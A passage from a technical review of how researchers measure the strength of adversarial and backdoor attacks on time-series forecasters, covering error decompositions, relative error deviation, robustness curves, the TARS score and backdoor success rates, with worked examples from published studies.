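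The starting values differ because the clean forecast is not equally far from the truth and the target. It is closer to the truth by MAE but closer to the target by MSE (0.270 from the target, compared with 0.274 from the truth).

### How a shift changes the error

The error to the truth is a poor measure of how far an attack moved the forecast. Let $e = f(x) - y$ be the clean forecast's error at each step and variable, and let $s = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$ be the shift that the attack causes. The attacked forecast's error is then $e + s$. Squaring it and averaging, with a bar for the mean, gives

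$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{attacked}} = \overline{(e+s)^2} = \overline{e^2} + 2\,\overline{e s} + \overline{s^2}.$$

The first term is the clean MSE and the last is the mean squared shift, which is never negative. The middle term is positive if the attack mostly pushes the forecast further in the direction of its existing errors, and negative if it mostly corrects them. Suppose the clean forecast is 0.05 too low at every step:

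| Shift at each step | Clean MSE | $2\,\overline{es}$ | $\overline{s^2}$ | Attacked MSE | Attacked MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.10$ | 0.0025 | $+0.0100$ | 0.0100 | 0.0225 | 0.15 |
| $+0.10$ and $-0.10$ in turn | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.10 |
| $+0.10$ | 0.0025 | $-0.0100$ | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| $+0.05$ | 0.0025 | $-0.0050$ | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the attack moved every forecast value by twice the clean error, but MAE and MSE did not change. In the last row, the attack reduced the forecast error to zero.

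An attack is certain to raise the MSE only if the root mean square of the shift in the forecast is more than twice the clean RMSE. In Su and colleagues' tests, iTransformer had a clean MSE of 0.398 on ETTh1 over 96 steps, so the shift would have to exceed about 1.26 standard deviations. Smaller shifts can leave the error unchanged, although an attacker who knows the true future values will avoid the ones that do.

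Even a shift that raises the MSE may raise it very little. If the clean errors average zero, adding a constant 0.1 to every forecast value raises the MSE by only 0.01, or about 2.5% for iTransformer on ETTh1. In a model with reversible instance normalisation, anyone can produce this shift by adding 0.1 to every input. Some of the transfer attacks that Su and colleagues tested raised the MSE by about as much.

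The decomposition also helps explain why SegRNN's MSE on Traffic fell by 3.8% under Bayesian optimisation. In a linear model, random changes with no preferred direction would make the middle term close to zero, so the MSE would rise slightly. The fall is therefore more likely to come from a small difference between the clean and attacked evaluations than from harmless noise.

For a targeted attack, the same formula holds with the target in place of the truth. The attacker wants the middle term to be as negative as possible, and the attack overshoots when the squared shift exceeds that term in magnitude. Reporting the mean squared shift, which is the MSE between the attacked and clean forecasts, would show how far either kind of attack moved the output.

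### When MAE and MSE disagree

For a given MAE, the MSE is lowest when the errors at all time steps are the same size and highest when all the error falls on one step. Attacks that cause a few large errors therefore tend to score higher on MSE, while attacks that spread small errors across many steps can score higher on MAE. For example, errors of 0.3 at four steps give an MAE of 0.30 and an MSE of 0.09, while errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 give an MAE of 0.25 and an MSE of 0.13. A non-targeted attacker would choose the first attack if maximising MAE and the second if maximising MSE.

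Su and colleagues' results contain a clear case. ATSG is FGSM with absolute error in place of squared error as its loss, and in their main tests each attack did better on the measure that it maximises. The figures are average percentage increases in error:

| Dataset and access | FGSM, MSE | ATSG, MSE | FGSM, MAE | ATSG, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, white-box | 6.1 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Electricity, white-box | 8.0 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
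| Traffic, white-box | 3.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| ETTh1, transfer | 4.28 | 4.04 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Electricity, transfer | 4.39 | 4.07 | 3.78 | 4.05 |
| Traffic, transfer | 0.58 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 1.41 |

In all six rows, FGSM is the stronger attack by MSE and ATSG is the stronger by MAE. But when each window had its own perturbation, ATSG raised TimesNet's MSE more than FGSM did.

An attack can even make a model's forecasts worse by one measure and better by the other. On Traffic, ATSG lowered SegRNN's MSE by 0.7% and raised its MAE by 1.1%. Su and colleagues list this among the attacks that failed to degrade the model, which is true only of the MSE. This can happen when many small errors grow while a few large ones shrink. For example, if errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 become 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.95, the MAE rises from 0.325 to 0.35 and the MSE falls from 0.258 to 0.243.

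The ranking of targeted attacks can also depend on the measure. On Electricity with DLinear, Feng and colleagues' PGD came closer to the target by MAE (0.175, against 0.204 for FGSM), but FGSM came closer by MSE (0.101, against 0.110 for PGD). Dividing the MSE by the square of the MAE shows how uneven the remaining distances are, since the ratio is 1 when they are all equal. The ratio is 2.4 for both the clean forecast and FGSM, and 3.6 for PGD. PGD brought much of the forecast close to the target but left some values far from it.

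Whether to rank attacks by MAE or MSE depends on how the harm to the victim grows with forecast error. MAE is the better guide when a company pays the same amount for every unit of error. If a grid operator's reserves absorb small errors and only large ones cause trouble, MSE reflects the harm more closely.

### What averages hide

Published errors are usually averages over variables, forecast steps and windows. Averaging over variables can hide serious damage to a few of them, as when five of 200 road sensors are attacked.

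Damage can also be concentrated at the end of the horizon. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* derives an upper bound on the error that an attack can cause in one such model, and this bound can grow exponentially with the length of the forecast. In an extreme case, a shift of 0.01 at the first of eight steps that doubles at each later step would reach 1.28 at the last, but its average would be only 0.32. The attack would barely affect an operator who acts on the first step but would badly mislead one who acts on the last. Reporting the error at each step would show this difference.

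Averages over windows mix forecasts that the attack made worse with forecasts that it happened to improve. When Heinrich and colleagues added random noise to the weather maps, their network's average RMSE fell from 5.24% to 5.22% of installed wind capacity. But their per-window score, which ignores improvements, averaged 0.93, where 1 would mean that the error rose in no window. The slight fall in average RMSE is odd, because they describe keeping the most harmful of 100 random draws.

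A few extreme results can also dominate a mean. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasters on simulated sensor and system faults, which are not attacks but raise the same problem. Averaged over all faults, iTransformer's MSE was 83, compared with 130 for a naive method that repeats the last value. Ranked by median percentage increase in error, however, the naive method came fourth and iTransformer last. The rankings differ partly because one uses absolute error and the other relative error, but Zhao and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme cases dominated the mean.

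### Percentage degradation

Su and colleagues express the strength of a non-targeted attack as a percentage:

$$\text{Degradation} = \frac{E_{\text{attacked}} - E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}} \times 100\%,$$

where $E$ is the MAE or the MSE to the truth. Dividing by the clean error puts datasets with very different errors on one scale, but the percentage depends on which measure $E$ is. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* reports that FGSM and BIM raised an LSTM's RMSE by 128% and 166% at a budget of 0.1. In MSE the same attacks would score about 419% and 605%.

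MI-TGAM raised the average MSE on Traffic by 9.5% and the MAE by 9.8%. If it had enlarged every error by 9.8%, the MSE would have risen by about 21%, so it must have enlarged the small errors proportionally more than the large ones.

Averaging percentages adds another choice, because the average of several percentage changes differs from the percentage change in the average error. FGSM perturbations computed on TimesNet, separately for each window, changed the MSE of three other models on Traffic by $+1.49\%$, $-3.03\%$ and $+2.04\%$. Su and colleagues average these to $+0.17\%$. In their main transfer results, however, they average the models' errors first and then compute the change. That method would give about $-0.25\%$ here, because SegRNN, the model whose error fell, has the largest clean error. The attack can therefore count as a weak success or a weak failure depending on the method,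 and neither average shows that the error rose for two models and fell for one.

Whether errors are averaged before or after taking the ratio can matter much more when the changes are large. In *TS-Fault*, TimesFM's average MSE under faults was about 315 times its average clean MSE, but the average of the six datasets' ratios was 555.

### Relative error deviation

Zhang and colleagues wanted one score for both kinds of attack, with higher values always meaning a stronger attack. They call it the relative error deviation (RED):

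$$\mathrm{RED} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{E_{\text{attacked}} - E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}} + \nu} & \text{for a non-targeted attack,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{E_{\text{clean}} - E_{\text{attacked}}}{E_{\text{clean}} + \nu} & \text{for a targeted attack.}\end{cases}$$

$E_{\text{clean}}$ and $E_{\text{attacked}}$ are the errors of the clean and attacked forecasts, measured against the true values for non-targeted attacks and against the target for targeted ones. The small constant $\nu$ prevents division by zero. If we ignore $\nu$, the non-targeted score is the degradation percentage divided by 100, and the targeted score is the share of the distance to the target that the attack removed.

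In both versions, a higher score means a stronger attack, but the ranges differ. An error cannot be negative, so a targeted attack can score at most $E_{\text{clean}}/(E_{\text{clean}}+\nu)$, which is just under 1, and it does so when it hits the target exactly. A non-targeted score has no upper limit, because a forecast can be arbitrarily wrong. The highest values in the main results are 0.796 for targeted attacks and 48.79 for non-targeted ones, both with PGD on TimesFM. The targeted attack removed about four fifths of the distance to its target, so these scores do not mean that the non-targeted attack worked 61 times as well.

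At the lower end, a non-targeted score cannot fall below about $-1$, but a targeted score has no limit because a failed attack can leave the forecast any distance from the target. A single failure can therefore greatly lower the average targeted score. For example, seven exact hits and one failure with a score of $-6.2$ average only 0.1. The median or the share of windows with a positive score would describe the attack better.

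A small clean error also inflates RED, as the table shows for non-targeted attacks on pretrained forecasters. The error here is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute true values. The last column is the clean error multiplied by $1 + \mathrm{RED}$, and its values are approximate because the published clean errors have only two decimal places.

| Attack, model and data | Clean error | RED | Attacked error |
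|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, TimesFM, US births | 0.02 | 3.16 | 0.08 |
| SimBA, TabPFN-TS, US births | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| PGD, TimesFM, US births | 0.02 | 30.28 | 0.63 |
| PGD, TimesFM, cloud computing | 0.91 | 14.59 | 14.2 |

A higher RED does not always mean a higher error under attack. Measured by RED, SimBA harmed TimesFM more than it harmed TabPFN-TS, but TimesFM under attack was still more accurate than TabPFN-TS without an attack. In the two PGD rows, RED is twice as high on births as on the cloud computing data, yet the error under attack is more than 20 times as high on the cloud computing data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore also plot absolute errors.

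Zhao and colleagues found the same effect with faults. The MSE of N-BEATS and FEDformer rose by similar amounts, 21.1 and 23.2, but their errors grew by factors of 54.6 and 22.6, because N-BEATS's clean error was less than half of FEDformer's. They report the absolute change, the ratio and the percentage side by side.

A more basic failure occurs when the clean forecast is used as the reference. The clean error is then zero, so the score becomes $E_{\text{attacked}}/\nu$ and depends on $\nu$, an arbitrary constant included only to prevent division by zero. An attack that moves the forecast by 0.01 scores a million with $\nu = 10^{-8}$ but 100 with $\nu = 10^{-4}$.

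Zhang and colleagues' printed algorithm has this flaw because it uses the clean forecast as the reference for both non-targeted attacks and the RED calculation. That procedure can never produce a negative value, but UniTS scores $-0.01$ on US births under SimBA, so the published scores cannot have come from it. Elsewhere the paper describes measuring accuracy against the truth, so the experiments presumably used the clean forecast to compute the attack and the truth to score it. To score movement away from the clean forecast, it is better to report the shift in standard deviations or divide it by the clean forecast's error against the truth.

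### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots the error at a range of attack budgets. It starts at the clean error, so it shows both the absolute level and the increase. Because it plots error and not a ratio, a small denominator can't inflate it. The 2024 LSTM experiment on electricity data gives enough numbers to sketch such a curve. The published percentages imply a clean RMSE of about 0.076.

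| Budget | FGSM, RMSE | FGSM, increase | BIM, RMSE | BIM, increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.076 | – | 0.076 | – |
| 0.05 | 0.117 | 53% | 0.129 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 0.174 | 128% | 0.203 | 166% |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 390% | 0.458 | 499% |

FGSM's first 0.05 of budget adds 0.041 to the RMSE, and the next 0.05 adds 0.057. This faster growth follows from the decomposition if the shift is proportional to the budget and not perfectly aligned with the clean errors. Some of the shift then corrects existing errors at small budgets, and the squared shift dominates only at larger ones. A test at one small budget can therefore understate how fast the damage grows. FGSM's curve can also flatten, as Mode and Hoque found, when the gradient at the clean input is no longer a good guide to increasing the error.

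The error curves of two models may cross as the attack budget grows. Suppose model P has a clean error of 0.30 that rises by 0.10 for every 0.1 of budget, and model Q has a clean error of 0.40 that rises by 0.04. At a budget of 0.1, P is still more accurate, with an error of 0.40 compared with Q's 0.44, even though P's error has risen by 33% and Q's by only 10%. At 0.25, Q is more accurate, with 0.50 compared with 0.55. Someone choosing a forecaster should compare the attacked errors at budgets a real attacker could use, because Q has the smaller percentage rise even where P gives the better forecast.

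Research on image classifiers suggests that crossings are common. Benchmarks usually use a single attack budget to rank models trained to resist attacks. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the budget in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under an L2 limit, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under an L-infinity limit.

A classifier's curve is easier to compute than a forecaster's. For each image, an attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the sizes of these perturbations give the share of images still classified correctly at every budget. A forecast has no label, so researchers must either repeat the attack at each budget or choose an unacceptable error and search for the smallest perturbation that causes it. Scionis and colleagues also summarise a curve by the area under it, up to the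 budget at which accuracy reaches zero. A forecaster's error has no such end point, so the area would depend on the range of budgets the researcher picked.

A curve's reliability depends on the attack used to produce it. Scionis and colleagues keep the best result from a pool of attacks for each image. For non-targeted attacks on a forecaster, the equivalent would be to keep the highest error that any attack achieved on each window at a given budget or a smaller one. The curve would then never fall as the budget grows, and on TimeMoE it would use SimBA's results where PGD failed.

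For a targeted attack, one curve should show the forecast's error against the attacker's target and another its error against the true values. With a good optimiser, the first error can only fall or level off, while the second may rise or fall. If both fall, as may have happened in Feng and colleagues' test on ETTh2, the forecast is moving closer to the target and also becoming more accurate.

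## Deciding whether a targeted attack has succeeded

A small distance between the attacked forecast and the attacker's target doesn't show that the attack worked, because the clean forecast may already have been close to the target. If the attacked forecast is 0.20 standard deviations from the target, the attack closed most of the distance if the clean forecast was 1.00 away, but almost none if it was 0.21 away. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also points out that when the target resembles the true future, an accurate forecast will be close to it even if the attack failed.

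Even when the starting distance is known, evaluators must decide how far the forecast has to move for the attack to count as a success. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* considers an attack unsuccessful if it changes the error only marginally, but gives no figure for "marginally".

### Criteria based on how the forecast is used

When a forecast feeds into a decision that has its own thresholds, researchers can count an attack as successful if it changes the decision. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that forecasts blood glucose so that an app can recommend insulin doses. The attacker tries to push the forecast above 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal, when the patient's glucose is actually normal or low, which could lead to an insulin overdose. For normal glucose, the attack succeeded up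 to 100% of the time on some fasting patients and 67.4% on others. After meals, the rates ranged from 44.2% to 97.9%.

These rates are hard to interpret because the attacker's false readings also have to lie above the same thresholds. If a forecaster just repeated its latest reading, the attack would succeed every time it altered that reading. A high success rate may therefore mean only that false readings produce false forecasts.

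A success rate based on a threshold can also rank attacks differently from an average error. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) reports both measures for attacks that falsify glucose readings. The success rate was higher for fasting patients, but the RMSE was higher after meals, when the false readings had to be higher.

A forecast that moves from 124 to 126 mg/dL crosses the fasting threshold, although the change is trivial. Elnawawy and colleagues therefore also calculate a risk score, which multiplies the squared shift in the forecast by a weight for the kind of mistake. The weight is 64 if a low forecast becomes high, 32 if a normal one becomes high, and 4 if a high one becomes normal. Moving a forecast from 90 to 210 mg/dL scores $32 \times 120^2 = 460{,}800$, while the reverse change scores 57,600. The researchers chose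 the weights themselves because they had no access to medical specialists.

In power systems, researchers can simulate the damage an attack causes. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, changed temperature forecasts by up to 4 °F, which could lower the load forecast by more than 1,000 MW. The simulated operator then scheduled too few generators. Over ten weeks of data, the researchers counted how often the operator had to cut off customers and how often the generators could not increase output fast enough. These counts depend on the operator's reserves as well as the forecast, so the same attack might do no harm in a system with more spare capacity.

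Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, define success by the path of a tropical cyclone. The weather model GraphCast makes a forecast, and a separate program extracts storm tracks from it. In the main test, the attacker alters GraphCast's forecast before the program reads it. The attack succeeds if at least half the positions on the target track lie within 1° of a predicted track, or 2° for forecasts of more than nine days. A predicted track counts as a false alarm if it never meets a target track or follows one only at the start. Matching the start is not enough because each target track begins where the original track does, so even an unaltered forecast matches part of it.

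On three-day forecasts, their attack produced 56% of the target tracks, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Heinrich and colleagues' PGD method produced 10%, with a false-alarm rate of 60%. The ranking of two other attacks depended on the measure. One matched more individual positions (20% against 18%) and the other produced more of the target tracks (32% against 30%), but both differences are within the margin of error.

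### Direction and distance

Without a decision to refer to, the criterion has to come from the sequences themselves. The easiest test to pass is direction. If $s_h$ is the shift that the attack causes at step $h$, the forecast moved toward the target $y'$ when

$$\sum_h s_h\,(y'_h - \hat y_h) > 0,$$

where $\hat y$ is the clean forecast. A random shift with no preferred direction passes this test half the time. So does every attack that overshoots and ends up further from the target than it began.

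The targeted form of relative error deviation is the share of the initial distance between the forecast and the target that the attack closes. It reveals overshooting but doesn't show whether the forecast became less accurate. A low share may mean that no perturbation within the budget could have reached the target.

### The Total Adversarial Robustness Score

Heinrich and colleagues measure how robust the attacked model is. An attack that misses its target can still ruin the forecast, so they score the loss of accuracy and the movement toward the target separately and then combine the two. Each score runs from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust).

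The Performance Robustness Score (PRS) compares the error to the true future $y$ before and after the attack:

$$\mathrm{PRS} = \min\left(\exp\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y_{\text{adv}}, y)}{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y, y)}\right),\, 1\right).$$

The Deformation Robustness Score (DRS) compares the distances to the target, with the clean forecast's distance on top:

$$\mathrm{DRS} = \min\left(\exp\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y, y')}{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat y_{\text{adv}}, y')}\right),\, 1\right).$$

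Both denominators also contain a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) combines the two in the same way that an F-score combines precision and recall:

$$\mathrm{TARS}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\mathrm{PRS}\cdot\mathrm{DRS}}{\beta^2\,\mathrm{PRS} + \mathrm{DRS}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either score is low. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the DRS.

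Suppose a wind farm will produce 30% of its capacity in every hour, the clean forecast is 35%, and the attacker wants a forecast of 75%. The attack moves the forecast to 55%. The error to the truth rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and the distance to the target falls from 0.40 to 0.20:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{PRS} &= \exp(1 - 0.25/0.05) = e^{-4} = 0.018\\
\mathrm{DRS} &= \exp(1 - 0.40/0.20) = e^{-1} = 0.368\\
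\mathrm{TARS}_1 &= \frac{2 \times 0.018 \times 0.368}{0.018 + 0.368} = 0.035
\end{aligned}$$

With $\beta = 2$ the total would be 0.076, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it would be 0.023.

The exponentials make the scores hard to read, but each score converts easily back to a fraction. If the attack raises the error by a fraction $r$, the PRS is $e^{-r}$. If it closes a share $q$ of the distance to the target, the DRS is $e^{-q/(1-q)}$.

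| Size of $r$ or $q$ | PRS | DRS |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.0001 |

An attack that moves the forecast three quarters of the way to the target scores close to zero, although the attacked forecast may still differ visibly from the target.

### The wind-power experiments

Heinrich and colleagues tested two kinds of model that forecast wind power eight hours ahead in hourly steps. The first was an LSTM, trained separately for each of ten wind farms in Australia. It takes the farm's last 12 hours of power output and a wind speed forecast for the next eight hours. The second was a convolutional network (CNN) that forecasts wind power for all of Germany from maps of forecast wind speed. Each map has 8,500 grid cells, and the model uses five hours of maps for each hour of output.

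The attacker could change only the wind speeds, by up to 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 m/s. According to the power curve of a common turbine, a change of this size should never alter the output by more than 10% of capacity. The attacker ran 100 steps of PGD toward each of four fixed target shapes. In semi-targeted attacks, the forecast had to stay within one of four ranges, each a quarter of capacity wide.

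The table gives the RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity, along with the lowest and highest average TARS. Adversarial training here means training only on inputs perturbed by non-targeted PGD.

| Model and training | Clean RMSE | RMSE, non-targeted PGD | TARS, four targets | TARS, four ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 12.90 | 15.30 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.78–0.84 |
| LSTM, adversarial | 13.24 | 14.99 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.82–0.88 |
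| CNN, ordinary | 5.24 | 46.18 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01–0.10 |
| CNN, adversarial | 6.22 | 7.77 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.46–0.67 |

The ordinary CNN is vulnerable by any criterion. If its forecasts had changed by no more than the physical limit of 10% of capacity, the RMSE under attack could not have exceeded about 15%. The actual RMSE was three times that, so the attack exploited the network's errors rather than the real effect of wind on power.

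The LSTM was much more robust. If all windows behaved alike, its DRS of 0.87 to 0.91 for the four targets would mean that the attack closed about 9% to 12% of the distance. The attack needed a budget of 3.0, roughly 10 m/s, to reach its targets. At that budget, the altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the desired power forecast. A correct model should forecast power of that shape from such wind speeds, so reaching the target does not always reveal a flaw.

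Adversarial training raised the CNN's DRS to between 0.85 and 0.90, about the same as the LSTM's. Its TARS remained lower because its PRS was only 0.65 to 0.79. This may be partly because the CNN's clean error is about half the LSTM's, and a small clean error inflates relative damage here as it does in relative error deviation.

### What a low TARS can hide

A low TARS can occur whether or not the attacker reached the target, so readers also need its two parts, the DRS and the PRS. If the attack ruins the forecast but moves it away from the target, the DRS is 1, the PRS is near zero and the total is near zero. The total can also be zero when the attack reaches its target. Suppose the truth is 30%, the clean forecast is 35% and the attacker's target is 32%. If the attack moves the forecast to exactly 32%, the forecast becomes more accurate, so the PRS is 1 but the DRS and the total are zero.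 The model then counts as completely vulnerable even though the attack helped its user. Fre-CW's targeted attack may have improved forecasts in this way on ETTh2.

The DRS can also mislead in semi-targeted attacks, where it measures how far the forecast lies outside the attacker's bounds. If the clean forecast is already within the bounds, the initial distance is zero and the DRS is 1, which normally means that the attack failed. Yet the attacked forecast may be inside the bounds and as wrong as they allow. If the clean forecast is just outside the bounds and the attack moves it inside, the DRS is zero. Wind output across Germany is often below a quarter of capacity, so many clean forecasts would already have been within the lowest range. This probably explains why the ordinary CNN had a DRS of 0.59 for that range and at most 0.18 for the other three.

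Averaging the scores creates a further difficulty. Heinrich and colleagues score each window and then take the mean, which depends heavily on the few windows where the attack had the least effect. Under non-targeted PGD, the ordinary CNN's mean PRS was 0.05, but calculating PRS from its average errors gives 0.0004. For each of the four targets, three quarters of the windows had a TARS below 0.0000005, so a mean of 0.01 is far higher than most windows' scores.

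They also set no cut-off below which an attack counts as successful, but they recommend calculating the score separately for every target that matters in a given application. This at least prevents a good score on an easy target from hiding a poor score on a hard one. Other measures can also replace the RMSE. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) uses all three scores for a sound classifier, with a measure of classification precision in the PRS.

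### Is a targeted attack harder to detect?

Govindarajulu and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks are harder to detect because they change the distribution of forecast errors less. On the share data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.137 for the PGD attack targeting a rise within a 50-step window and 0.959 for the non-targeted PGD attack.

Much of this gap reflects how many forecasts each attack altered, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose an attack alters a share $p$ of the forecasts and leaves the rest alone. If clean errors are similar inside and outside the altered part, the cumulative distribution of all the errors is

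$$F_{\text{mixed}} = (1-p)\,F_{\text{clean}} + p\,F_{\text{attacked}},$$

so its largest gap from $F_{\text{clean}}$ is $p$ times the gap for an attack on every forecast. The published statistics fit a sample of 247 errors, which makes $p$ about 0.20 for 50 altered steps. Raising all the forecasts scored 0.676, and multiplying that by 50/247 gives 0.137, the published value for the time window. Each altered forecast was therefore just as conspicuous as before. A non-targeted attack on the same 50 steps would score about 0.19, which is a much fairer comparison than 0.959.

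The usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect the attack that scored 0.137. With 247 errors in each sample, the test finds a difference at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds about 0.12, though this threshold is approximate because neighbouring errors are related. The same kind of attack scored 0.152 on the household electricity data, also above the threshold. Only the attacks that capped the forecasts scored lower under PGD. Govindarajulu and colleagues report the statistics without significance levels.

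A low statistic can also mean that an attack did very little, since an attack with no effect scores zero. Targeted attacks can be highly visible. When FGSM raised all the household forecasts, it scored 1.0, the same as a non-targeted attack.

The test also requires the true future values, so a defender could run it only after the forecast period has passed. Checking the inputs would be faster. Govindarajulu and colleagues found that their perturbations add high-frequency components, which they say a simple frequency check could detect.

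### How backdoor studies measure success

An attacker who plants a backdoor needs the forecaster to follow the target pattern when the trigger is present and to forecast normally otherwise. Lin and colleagues report an error for each condition: the MAE between forecasts and the target pattern on triggered inputs, and the MAE between forecasts and the true values on clean inputs. As a baseline, they also report how far an unpoisoned model's forecasts are from the target. The table gives their results for three models on PEMS03, a road traffic dataset. "Random" means that they poisoned the training data with random triggers instead of optimised ones.

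| Model | To target, unpoisoned | To target, random | To target, BackTime | To truth, unpoisoned | To truth, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 28.63 | 29.30 | 20.83 | 20.00 | 21.23 |
| FEDformer | 39.86 | 15.70 | 14.05 | 15.78 | 16.34 |
| Autoformer | 38.38 | 20.98 | 17.68 | 16.03 | 17.12 |

A natural standard is that a targeted attack succeeds when the model's forecasts are about as close to the attacker's target as its forecasts on clean data are to the truth. BackTime meets this standard against TimesNet on traffic data.

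On FEDformer, the random triggers achieved 94% of BackTime's reduction in distance, so optimising the trigger added little there. On TimesNet, they did not reduce the distance at all. Without this baseline, BackTime's trigger design would seem to matter most on FEDformer, where the distance fell furthest.

Papers on later attacks report similar pairs of errors. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes TDBA, a backdoor that can place the pattern later in the forecast, and measures the distance to the target only at the chosen positions.

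*The Target Betrays the Trigger*, which tests its defence SafeTime against both of these backdoors, reports a success rate alongside the two errors. A forecast counts as a success if its MAE to the target is lower than its MAE to the truth over the steps the target covers. Some forecasts will pass by chance, so the paper subtracts the success rate of the same model without the trigger and calls the difference the implanted effect.

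| Backdoor | Success with trigger | Success without trigger | Implanted effect | Unpoisoned model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | 0.795 | 0.151 | 0.644 | 0.230 |
| TDBA | 0.540 | 0.355 | 0.185 | 0.489 |

TDBA has a success rate of 54%, but 35.5% of forecasts pass without a trigger. Models trained on clean data passed 48.9% of the time when they received the trigger (last column), so poisoning the training data added only about five percentage points, and the trigger works mostly like an ordinary input perturbation.

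Researchers could apply the same correction to evasion attacks by subtracting the share of clean forecasts that are already closer to the target than to the truth. The criterion is still crude because, if the truth is 100 and the target is 200, it counts forecasts of 151 and 400 as successes, although the second misses the target by 200. The paper therefore also reports the MAE to the target, which measures the size of such misses. On PEMS03, SafeTime raised that error from 17.5 to 39.1 under the BackTime attack and lowered the clean error from 19.1 to 18.4, so it kept forecasts further from the attacker's target without making ordinary forecasts worse.

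### Which figures to report

Four distances and a baseline are enough to distinguish the cases above. The attacks in this table are invented, and each ends 0.20 from its target. The last column gives the closest result from many random perturbations with the same budget.

| Case | To target, before | To target, after | To truth, before | To truth, after | To target, best noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
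| Steered forecast | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Nearby target | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Improved forecast | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Unstable model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Only the first row is good evidence of a harmful targeted attack. In the second, the forecast hardly moved. In the third, the attack worked but made the forecast more accurate. In the last, the model is vulnerable, but random noise does almost as well, so we learn little about the attack method.

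The noise baseline is the figure most often missing. Heinrich and colleagues tried 100 random perturbations per window, matching PGD's 100 steps, but kept the one that most increased the error relative to the true values rather than the one that came closest to each target. For the LSTM, PGD closed only about a tenth of the distance to the target, and comparing it with the closest random perturbation would show how much of that movement required gradients.

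Studies that report averages of these distances should also report the share of windows in which the attack met a stated criterion. Heinrich and colleagues perturbed each overlapping wind-farm window separately, so their results probably overstate what an attacker could achieve under the consistency rule of Su and colleagues.
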